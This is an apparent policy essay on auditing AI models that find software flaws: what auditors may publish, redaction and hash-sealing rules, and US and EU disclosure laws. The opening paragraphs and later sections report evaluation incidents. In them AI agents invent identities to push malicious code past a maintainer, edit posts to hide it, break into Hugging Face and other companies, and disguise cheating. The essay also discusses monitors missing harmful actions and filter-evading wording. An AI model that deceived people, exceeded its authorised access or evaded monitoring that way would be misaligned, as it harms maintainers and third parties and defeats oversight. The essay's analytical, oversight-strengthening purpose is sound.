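In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute admits that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on somebody being alert.

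The institute acknowledged that some tasks contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The test also had no live monitoring. The institute's general security system detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

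AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them, and was able to resume most of its work. It also planned to have METR review the incident as an outside check.

These precautions may matter more with newer models. In a September 28 post, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

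Cutting off the internet is only a partial solution. The agents at OpenAI were in separate sandboxes but communicated through a software store that everyone had presumably considered harmless. Isolation also makes a test less realistic, so the model may look weaker than it would in an attacker's hands. The institute is trying to keep tests realistic by controlling which connections an agent can make, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

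An accreditation scheme should therefore examine an auditor's security as well as its skill in statistics. A small university group might be able to judge 200 candidates but not be secure enough to run an unfiltered model that can break into company networks. The group could work from the candidate list and triage records, which involve no live model, while a few well-protected sites run the attack tests. Tests of false alarms on patched code fall in between, since they need the model but can usually run without a connection to the outside world, as Anthropic's searches for vulnerabilities did.

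## Deciding what an auditor may publish

An auditor who has read a company's candidate list and run its model without safeguards knows some things that would help criminals and others that would only embarrass the company. The company can reasonably ask the auditor not to publish the dangerous material. But if the company has the right to cut the report, it can also remove the embarrassing material, and readers usually can't tell which kind was removed.

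### What each kind of information could do

| Information | Who could misuse it | How long the danger lasts | Does a total remove it? | Does a delay remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws | Criminals and foreign spies | Until most users install the patch | Yes, if it covers many products | Mostly |
| Attack methods, such as wording that gets past a filter | Criminals | Until developers fix every model the method works on | Yes | Only if the fixes work |
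| Trade secrets | Rival developers | Months or years | Not if the total is itself the secret | Usually |
| Customers' data | Criminals and the customers' competitors | Often indefinitely | Yes, if it covers many customers | No |
| Aggregate rates | Attackers choosing a target or a model | Until the next patch or model | A larger group may help | Yes, but the rate also goes out of date |

A flaw stays dangerous after the patch comes out. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and a hospital may take months to update a device that nurses use every day.

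Attack methods tend to remain useful after a single flaw is fixed. If an auditor finds a wording that gets harmful requests past one company's filter, the same wording may work on other companies' models. The auditor can safely publish the share of requests that got through, but should withhold the wording until somebody has tried it on those other models.

Trade secrets cause the most argument, because outsiders can rarely judge what a secret is worth. The auditor can often work around them. If a company's findings are unusually precise because of a secret filter, for example, the auditor can publish precision before and after filtering without explaining how the filter works, and readers lose almost nothing. No such workaround exists when the secret is itself the main evidence.

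The table has no row for embarrassment to the company. Reporting that a model has a precision of 20% on hospital software might reduce the company's sales, but nobody can use that figure to break into a hospital's systems.

### When a total gives something away

Schneier and Lie asked for aggregate metrics because a total reveals no single vulnerability. That is nearly always true, but a total that covers very few products can identify one of them. Suppose a report lists two unpatched critical flaws under "infusion pumps", and the company scanned only one manufacturer's pump. The report doesn't describe the flaws, but an attacker can learn from it that the pump has them. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost almost $20,000, so knowing where to look can save an attacker a lot of money.

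Publishing totals for larger groups doesn't always conceal whose products have flaws, because readers can subtract one total from another. If one table gives 26 unpatched flaws in medical devices from seven manufacturers, and another gives 24 from the six that don't make pumps, the pump maker has two. A large group also conceals nothing when every member has the same result. If all ten products in a category have an unpatched critical flaw, publishing that count reveals that each product has one.

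Attackers can also use published success rates to choose a model. Suppose one public model produces a working exploit in 40% of attempts and another in 4%. An attacker would choose the first, but could identify it without the published rates by trying each model ten times. At $20 an attempt, this would cost $400 and produce about four exploits from the first model and probably none from the second. Keeping the rates secret would hinder attackers only slightly, and regulators and customers would not learn about the difference.

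A detailed breakdown of a safeguard's failures is more dangerous to publish than the overall rate. If a filter stops 95% of harmful requests in English but only 60% in Welsh, publishing both figures would show attackers that requests in Welsh are more likely to get through. The auditor should publish the overall rate at once, tell the company and the regulator about the weak point, and publish the breakdown after the company has fixed the problem.

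With those exceptions, an auditor can safely publish aggregate rates, and a company that wants to withhold one should have to explain how an attacker would use it.

### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set conditions for embedding evaluators in the two companies.

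However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working on site could take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

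Both precautions have drawbacks. Staff may be less candid with an auditor if a colleague is in the room. A ban on working for two companies at once is more reasonable, but few people can do this work, so the ban should apply to individuals, not whole firms.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

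Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

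The story relies on a few unnamed people, but the replies confirm much of it. Anthropic's exception for new firms is awkward, because a new firm has the least reputation and the most to gain from being invited back. The company has a stronger case for correcting a new firm's factual mistakes, which doesn't require a right to approve the report. OpenAI's test of whether cuts are "large" is also wrong, because one deleted sentence can matter more than 20 deleted pages.

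Stricter terms for the companies are evidently possible. According to one contract seen by Reuters, companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Until a law or an agreed standard settles the matter, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that in September more than two dozen organizations were still asking for the release of the White House's voluntary AI security framework.

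On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), but it does have a right to redact, which it soon used.

### What METR could tell its readers

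METR published two sets of findings on Anthropic in the following weeks, under different terms. Neither concerned vulnerability reports, but comparing them shows how a right to cut material can affect what an auditor publishes.

The earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, so outsiders had some basis for judging the monitoring. But the reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public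 evidence suggested.

Such an omission can easily change a rate. Suppose a public report describes 20 harmful actions by a model, all of which the monitors caught, and the private version adds five that they missed. A reader of the public version would calculate a detection rate of 100%, but the true rate is 80%.

Jurkovic and colleagues still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Readers therefore learned which conclusion the hidden examples supported, though not what they contained, and that conclusion is most of what matters to someone deciding how far to trust the company's monitoring.

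Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but the veto seems inconsistent with what it had told Reuters a week earlier about evaluators it had worked with before. It had already worked with METR, whose *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on both redacted and unredacted drafts a year earlier. The inconsistency probably arose because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced its new terms. Even an unused veto can do harm, because a reviewer may leave out a sentence that the company would probably strike.

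The November findings drew on much deeper access and were redacted much more heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

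That is a real concern. A total can be a trade secret, because rivals can use a single number for how much faster a company does research to judge whether a method is worth copying. But some differences between the public and private documents are harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under two. The company thought this was probably too high, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

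A regulator whose rules depend on whether the company has passed a threshold could learn a great deal from the difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2, perhaps more", while a rival would learn little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

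Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had objected in September to relying on verdicts without evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden. Experts have no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI escapes human control, so an auditor's verdict on it is partly an opinion, and other experts need the evidence to form their own.

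This objection is weaker for error rates. An auditor can report that 88 of 200 randomly chosen candidates were real, and explain how it drew and judged them, without describing any of the flaws. Readers can then calculate a margin of error. Companies therefore have less excuse for cutting material from an audit of false alarms than from an assessment of research speed.

### Rules for cutting a report

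The auditor can write one report in three versions, so that secrets stay with the people who need them:

| | Public version | Regulator's version | Auditor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions, and how sure the auditor is | The same | The same | The same |
| Error and success rates | Large groups | Every group | Every group, with each verdict |
| Unpatched flaws | Number only | Number for each product | Full details |
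| Ways past the safeguards | Overall miss rate | Description of each weak point | Working examples |
| Trade secrets | Left out, with a reason | Included where a conclusion depends on them | Everything the auditor saw |

The first row matters most. A shorter version may leave out evidence, but it should not sound more certain than the full one. Anthropic's August wording about the factor of two made this mistake.

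Companies and evaluators already use two versions of a report, one unredacted and one redacted. METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the planned redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Regulators often need to know which products are at risk but not how to attack them, so a separate version for them is useful. Government files are an attractive target for thieves, so it is better for the auditor to keep working exploits and let officials inspect them there.

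Each cut to the published report should have an expiry date, after which the auditor publishes the missing passage unless the company gives a new reason to wait. Passages about single flaws can follow the usual disclosure deadlines. A trade secret might get a year, which is a long time for a company that replaces its models every few months.

To deal with small totals, the auditor might set a minimum group size, for example publishing a figure only if it covers at least ten findings from at least three manufacturers, with no manufacturer supplying more than half. A statistician would want to set the actual thresholds after looking at real data. The auditor also has to compare each new table with the old ones, in case readers can work out a withheld figure by subtracting one table from another. Anthropic's dashboard avoids most of the problem because its filters sort findings by severity,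 assessor and date, and Anthropic names a project in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes.

The rule will hide some of the figures the public most needs, such as those for hospital devices, where there may be only a handful of findings each quarter. Pooling a year's findings would usually allow the auditor to publish a figure, but it would mix results from several models.

The report should give the reason for every cut and say roughly what is missing. METR did this for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. In reply to a question on LessWrong, Sato listed three kinds of redacted material: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. The November assessment of Anthropic goes further by including a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But METR found some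 redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In such cases, the report should give only the category, such as "trade secret".

The auditor also needs the right to tell readers whether redactions affect the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with an assurance that it mentions every redaction important to its conclusions, as does the report on the Hugging Face attack. Readers can then disregard most of the redactions. When a redaction does affect a conclusion, the auditor should say which conclusion and in which direction, as Jurkovic and colleagues did for the monitoring.

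Companies sometimes improve a report after reading the auditor's draft, which is welcome but can hide the original mistake. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had miscounted a missing survey answer as a negative one and that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It explained the differences in an appendix and recommended the original. Auditors of error rates should do the same, because the first draft shows how reliable a company's numbers are before anyone has checked them.

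### Sealing the full report with a hash

Years may pass before the public sees the full report, and somebody could alter it in the meantime. A published hash, the kind of fingerprint Anthropic uses for its withheld findings, guards against this. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor finishes the report and adds a long random string to the file.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512, which turns a file of any length into 128 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different result.
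3. It publishes the hash somewhere that neither it nor the company can edit, such as a newspaper or several independent archives.
4. It leaves sealed copies of the file with the regulator and another trusted party.
5. When the secrecy period ends, it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

If the two hashes match, the released file is the one that existed when the hash was published. To cheat, someone would need two different files with the same hash, and finding such a pair would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

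The long random string in the sealed file prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file held only the sentence "Precision was 62%", an outsider could hash that sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which result matched the file's hash.

When an auditor cuts paragraphs from a report, it can hash each one separately, with a different random string, and print the hash in its place. When a cut paragraph is published later, readers can confirm that it is the one that was missing.

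A hash doesn't prove that a report is true or complete. A false report can be hashed too, and the auditor may never have seen some of the company's failed runs. A hash also doesn't show how many other reports exist, so a dishonest company could hash ten versions with different precision figures and later publish the one that looks best. The remedy is to number the hashes in a public list and require an explanation for each one whose report stays unpublished. Anthropic's ledger has a partial safeguard of this kind, because the company marks withdrawn entries and keeps their hashes.

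The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. A skeptic should therefore count only from the day an outsider could have saved a copy of the hash. The hash is also useless if nobody ever opens the file, so someone other than the company must hold a copy of the file.

### A model clause, and the objections to it

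A contract or law could combine these rules in a few sentences:

1. The auditor decides its findings and publishes them within 30 days of completing the audit. The company may correct facts and add a reply, but may not veto or edit the report.
2. The company may ask for a cut only to protect an unpatched flaw, an attack method, a trade secret or a customer's data. The report states the reason for each cut and the date it expires, no more than a year away unless a referee extends it.
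3. The company may not cut an error rate or success rate that meets the minimum group size.
4. The auditor may always say whether a cut affects a conclusion, and in which direction.
5. An independent referee settles disputes within 14 days. Until then the disputed passage stays out of the public version, but the regulator receives it.
6. The auditor publishes a hash of the full report on the same day as the public version.

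A company would object most strongly to the fourth sentence. If an auditor writes that secret evidence makes the company's safeguards look weaker, the company can't rebut this without revealing the secret, and printing its reply beside the finding helps only a little. The company would also point out that publishing a passage, unlike withholding one, can't be undone. It might therefore want the referee to have technical experts and to extend the one-year limit readily for a method that still gives the company an advantage.

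It would probably also object to the third sentence, arguing that a research speed-up is a kind of success rate. The clause should therefore name the rates it covers, and the minimum reporting set would be a sensible list to use.

The auditor would complain that "trade secret" could cover almost anything. Anthropic's cuts in November were all supposed to protect confidential information, and they removed most of the best evidence. A company could also dispute every paragraph, leaving the referee hundreds of decisions to make in 14 days. A fee for each rejected request might discourage this. Maintainers and customers would object that even 30 days is slow if they are already receiving the model's reports.

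If the two sides have to compromise, the auditor should agree to withhold evidence before it agrees to drop the fourth sentence. Readers can make some use of a finding without its evidence if they know that the evidence is missing and which way it points. Without that sentence, a company could remove five missed attacks from a report, and the report would show a perfect detection rate.

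## Making audits and disclosure compulsory

A publication clause binds only the companies that sign it, and a company with embarrassing error rates has good reason not to sign. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and two bills are before the US Congress. None of these laws or bills requires a company to publish a false-alarm rate.

### The laws and bills so far

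Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also state how far outside evaluators took part, but they may lawfully report that none did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

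New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act's final amendment on March 27, 2026. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

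The EU's AI Act has applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could start fining their developers a year later. These developers must evaluate their models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It lists cyberattacks among the main risks and calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, for example when a model is no riskier than one already assessed.

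Sponsors from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by September beyond referral to committees. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, dates from March and was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).

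| | Who must comply | Outside audit | Error or success rates named | Who sees the results | Largest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Not required | None | The public sees risk summaries; state officials see incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same, for models in New York | Not required | None | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
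| EU AI Act and code | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Outside evaluation under the code only, with exceptions | None | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations; audits start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier's assessment every six months | None | The public sees a summary and a redacted report; federal officials can see everything | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order; $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting and audit rules |
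| H.R. 8094 | Providers of models that are good at risky tasks, very widely used or above 10²⁶ calculations; fully open-source models are exempt | Not required | "Performance under evaluation", but no particular rate | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the public | The FTC's penalties for unfair or deceptive practices |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A risk assessment might well include how often a model's attacks succeed. It would hardly ever include a false-alarm rate, because false alarms waste maintainers' time but don't cause harm on that scale. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that advertised 95% precision when the true figure was 40% would probably not break that rule, though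 it might break general laws against deceptive advertising.

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own plan. If the plan never mentions error rates, the company can pass without measuring any. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier judges every six months whether the plan itself is adequate. Verifiers must propose their own metrics when they apply for a license. A verifier could therefore ask for the figures in the minimum reporting set without any change to the bill. But another verifier might choose different figures, and readers then couldn't compare the companies.

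H.R. 8094 comes closest to naming rates that companies must report. It requires them to disclose how their models perform on public or industry-standard benchmarks and what precautions they take with risky subjects, including cybersecurity. It is the only one of the four American texts that doesn't list trade secrets as a reason to redact. However, a company could comply by running its own benchmark tests, which wouldn't show how many false alarms maintainers receive.

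In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, published by Politico in October, was milder. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no license, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Those evaluators would be well placed to check error rates if the law required it.

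Companies want a single federal rule instead of separate ones in California, New York and Colorado, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. That is reasonable, since separate rules can duplicate paperwork. But the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If Congress left error rates out of the federal rule, states would have little room to require any that relate to catastrophic risk. States would still control their own purchasing, so California could refuse to buy a security scanner for its hospitals unless the seller provided audited precision and recall.

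The bill would also have changed how the government issued its abrupt order in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Under the bill's emergency procedure, officials who restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to give a written basis for the order, grant the company a hearing on request, and let it see the government's evidence. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the public would see any final order, with redactions.

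### Why OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. SB 53 was already in force, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger its reporting duty. The law requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", and it recognizes four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Did the breach qualify? |
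|---|---|
| Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this causes death or injury | No, since nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | No, the damage was far below the threshold |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, for the same reason as the weights |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception | Arguable |

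The deception clause is the closest fit, because the agents spent days trying to make their cheating look honest. The definition exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception, and this test was designed to elicit exploits. Goyal and colleagues read the exemption more broadly, as covering any behavior during an evaluation. OpenAI's better defense is probably that the breach didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether it did is a matter of opinion, and under SB 53 the company makes that judgment first.

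The RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but copies California's definition, so it wouldn't have helped. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer's loss of control of a model even if no one is killed or injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours. The EU's code asks companies to report serious model-related cybersecurity breaches within five days, but it's less clear whether that covers an unreleased prototype.

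Even a reportable breach would have stayed out of public view, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027.

A reporting duty triggered by an injury also leaves out near misses, which are far more common and often just as informative. Reporting error rates on a schedule avoids this problem because nobody has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

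### The unpublished American framework

The United States also has a voluntary system. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and that they finished it by the August deadline. On August 4, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others.

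The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks, summarized in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said the government had not clearly defined the last two terms. A developer can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail, and the company's employees may have only limited use of it. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

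The administration told the companies that it would not publish the framework. Semafor reports that officials said this at the same meeting where they announced a public event to promote it. Some test details need to stay secret, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them. But that doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access.

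Critics objected for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only tech companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security services. By September, groups from the left and right were jointly asking for the framework to be published.

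Smaller companies worry that customers may come to prefer models that look "government-approved", but they can't easily volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't know whether they could take part.

A secret review could make a release safer if the government's testers are good, but it doesn't help maintainers or hospitals, because they won't learn the results.

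### The case for compulsion

The argument for compulsory audits and reporting has five premises:

1. People outside the companies bear costs that depend on these error and success rates.
2. Only the companies have the records needed to calculate them.
3. Some companies will not publish the rates unless they have to.
4. A rate is much less useful if no outsider has checked it.
5. Measuring, checking and publishing the rates costs less than the harm done by not knowing them.

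AI models that find software flaws can create work for people outside the companies that develop them. Curl's maintainers spent hours on Mythos's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one. They weren't Anthropic's customers and couldn't charge the company for their time.

The companies' monopoly on the records is nearly complete, though not quite. Outsiders can test a released model on known flaws and patched code. They can't reconstruct how many candidates a company discarded, or what its unreleased models did. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, stress that the public has no way to know what it isn't being told. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody had noticed at the time. (Freedman runs Fathom,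 an organization that supports the FRONTIER Act, but the incident doesn't depend on Fathom's view of it.)

The most contested premise is that companies wouldn't publish the rates voluntarily, and economists have a serious argument that they would. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* argues that one company's good behavior doesn't commit the next. It calls Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview responsible, but says that little in current law would reliably make a rival show similar restraint. The same applies to disclosure. Anthropic publishes thousands of ledger entries, while OpenAI and Google publish almost nothing comparable, and all three comply with the law.

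Anthropic's 94.2% precision figure illustrates the need for outside checks. It covers a selected group of findings, and only an auditor with the full list could measure how much the rest differ.

The premise about cost and benefit has the least evidence because nobody has measured the harm, but a rough comparison of hours is possible. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without outside review. If each takes four hours to check, maintainers would spend 12,900 hours on them. An audit of 200 candidates by two reviewers takes 1,600 hours. The audit would therefore save as much time as it took if knowing the error rates spared maintainers about an eighth of their checking, for example by showing which classes of report they can safely leave until last. This comparison leaves out both the benefit to hospitals and regulators and the work of running the scheme.

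If all five premises hold, they justify compulsory reporting and auditing of a short list of rates. Licensing models or blocking releases would need a separate argument about how dangerous the models are.

### Would companies disclose without a law?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers why a seller might voluntarily reveal even bad news. Suppose five companies sell vulnerability scanners with precisions of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Customers know these five figures but not which scanner each belongs to. If no company discloses its figure, customers assume the average, 50%, for every scanner.

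The company with 90% gains by publishing its figure. The four companies still silent then average 40%, so the company with 70% publishes too. That leaves an average of 30%, and the company with 50% publishes. The last two average 20%, so the company with 30% publishes as well. Only the worst company is still silent, and customers can work out why. This argument implies that a disclosure law is unnecessary, because a company already looks as bad to customers by staying silent as it would by publishing its figure.

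The argument depends on assumptions that mostly fail here.

The market can reward precision only if customers can check companies' claims. Otherwise, a company with 30% precision can claim 90%, and an honest claim of 90% tells customers little. Laws against deceptive advertising discourage outright lies, but a company can produce a high figure without lying by choosing which findings to review, and customers can't see the list of candidate findings. An audit would make the claims checkable, so it would strengthen the market mechanism instead of replacing it.

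**Disclosure costs almost nothing.** Suppose precision is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and publishing costs a company as much as losing *c* points of precision would. A company with precision *x* gains by publishing only if *x* − *c* is higher than the average of the silent companies. If everyone below *x* is silent, their average is *x*/2, so the company that is just indifferent has

*x* − *c* = *x*/2, or *x* = 2*c*

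If publishing hurts a company as much as losing 15 points would, every company scoring below 30% stays silent. Audit fees may be small, but the harm from bad publicity may not be, as the criticism of Anthropic's dashboard suggests.

**The example assumes that everyone uses the same scale.** A company either publishes its precision or customers can see that it hasn't. Real companies can also report a change without the level. OpenAI, for instance, reported that false positives had fallen by more than half but didn't give the starting level. A customer who doesn't know the difference between a level and a change will mistake that for disclosure.

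The argument also holds only if the audience knows the company has the figure and can punish it for keeping quiet. A company may be silent because it never measured its recall. The maintainers who receive unwanted reports aren't customers, so they can't punish the company by withholding purchases.

Sellers can benefit from withholding information even when none of these problems is severe. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Fat content is cheap to measure, easy to check and reported in the same unit for every product. Before the law, producers voluntarily labelled low-fat dressings but left most of the fattier ones unlabelled. The fattiest dressings lost market share once labels were compulsory, so some shoppers had evidently not realised that unlabelled dressings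 tended to be high in fat.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related filings in which American public companies had announced important events since late 2022. Almost all concerned deals and financial results rather than risks. In their annual reports, 56% of Fortune 500 companies mentioned AI as a risk, but academic research cited in the paper found such passages superficial and full of stock phrases. Annual reports are compulsory, so requiring companies to discuss a subject is not enough if the law doesn't specify what they must report.

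Strauss and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 rule that they think has made cyberattack reports faster and easier to compare. The rule gives public companies four business days to report an attack once they judge it important to investors. Extending it to AI would have missed the companies that matter most here, OpenAI and Anthropic, because both were private when the brief came out in October 2025.

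### Objections and replies

#### Fixed metrics invite gaming and go out of date

If a law required 90% precision, a developer could comply by discarding every candidate its model was unsure about, and many real flaws would go unreported. A test written into law would also become outdated. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a new network test within eight months because models kept beating the old one.

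Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act does not write any testing method into law. It licenses competing verifiers, lets them improve their methods, and revokes a license when the methods become obsolete. This keeps the methods current, but nobody can compare the figures that competing methods produce. It would be better for the law to fix the definitions, such as what goes into the numerator and denominator of precision, and for a technical body to update the test sets. The test sets need updating as models improve, but the meaning of precision has not changed since before Mythos. Gaming is also harder if the law sets no pass mark and requires developers to report precision and recall together, since a developer that hides uncertain candidates lowers its recall.

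#### Small companies bear more of the cost

At $150 an hour, 1,600 hours of review cost $240,000. Running a model on 1,000 pairs of flawed and patched programs might add $120,000. The total of $360,000 is about 0.1% of yearly AI spending for a developer that has just reached the FRONTIER Act's audit threshold, but 7% for a startup that spends $5 million a year. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, and that critics fear rules that would entrench those companies.

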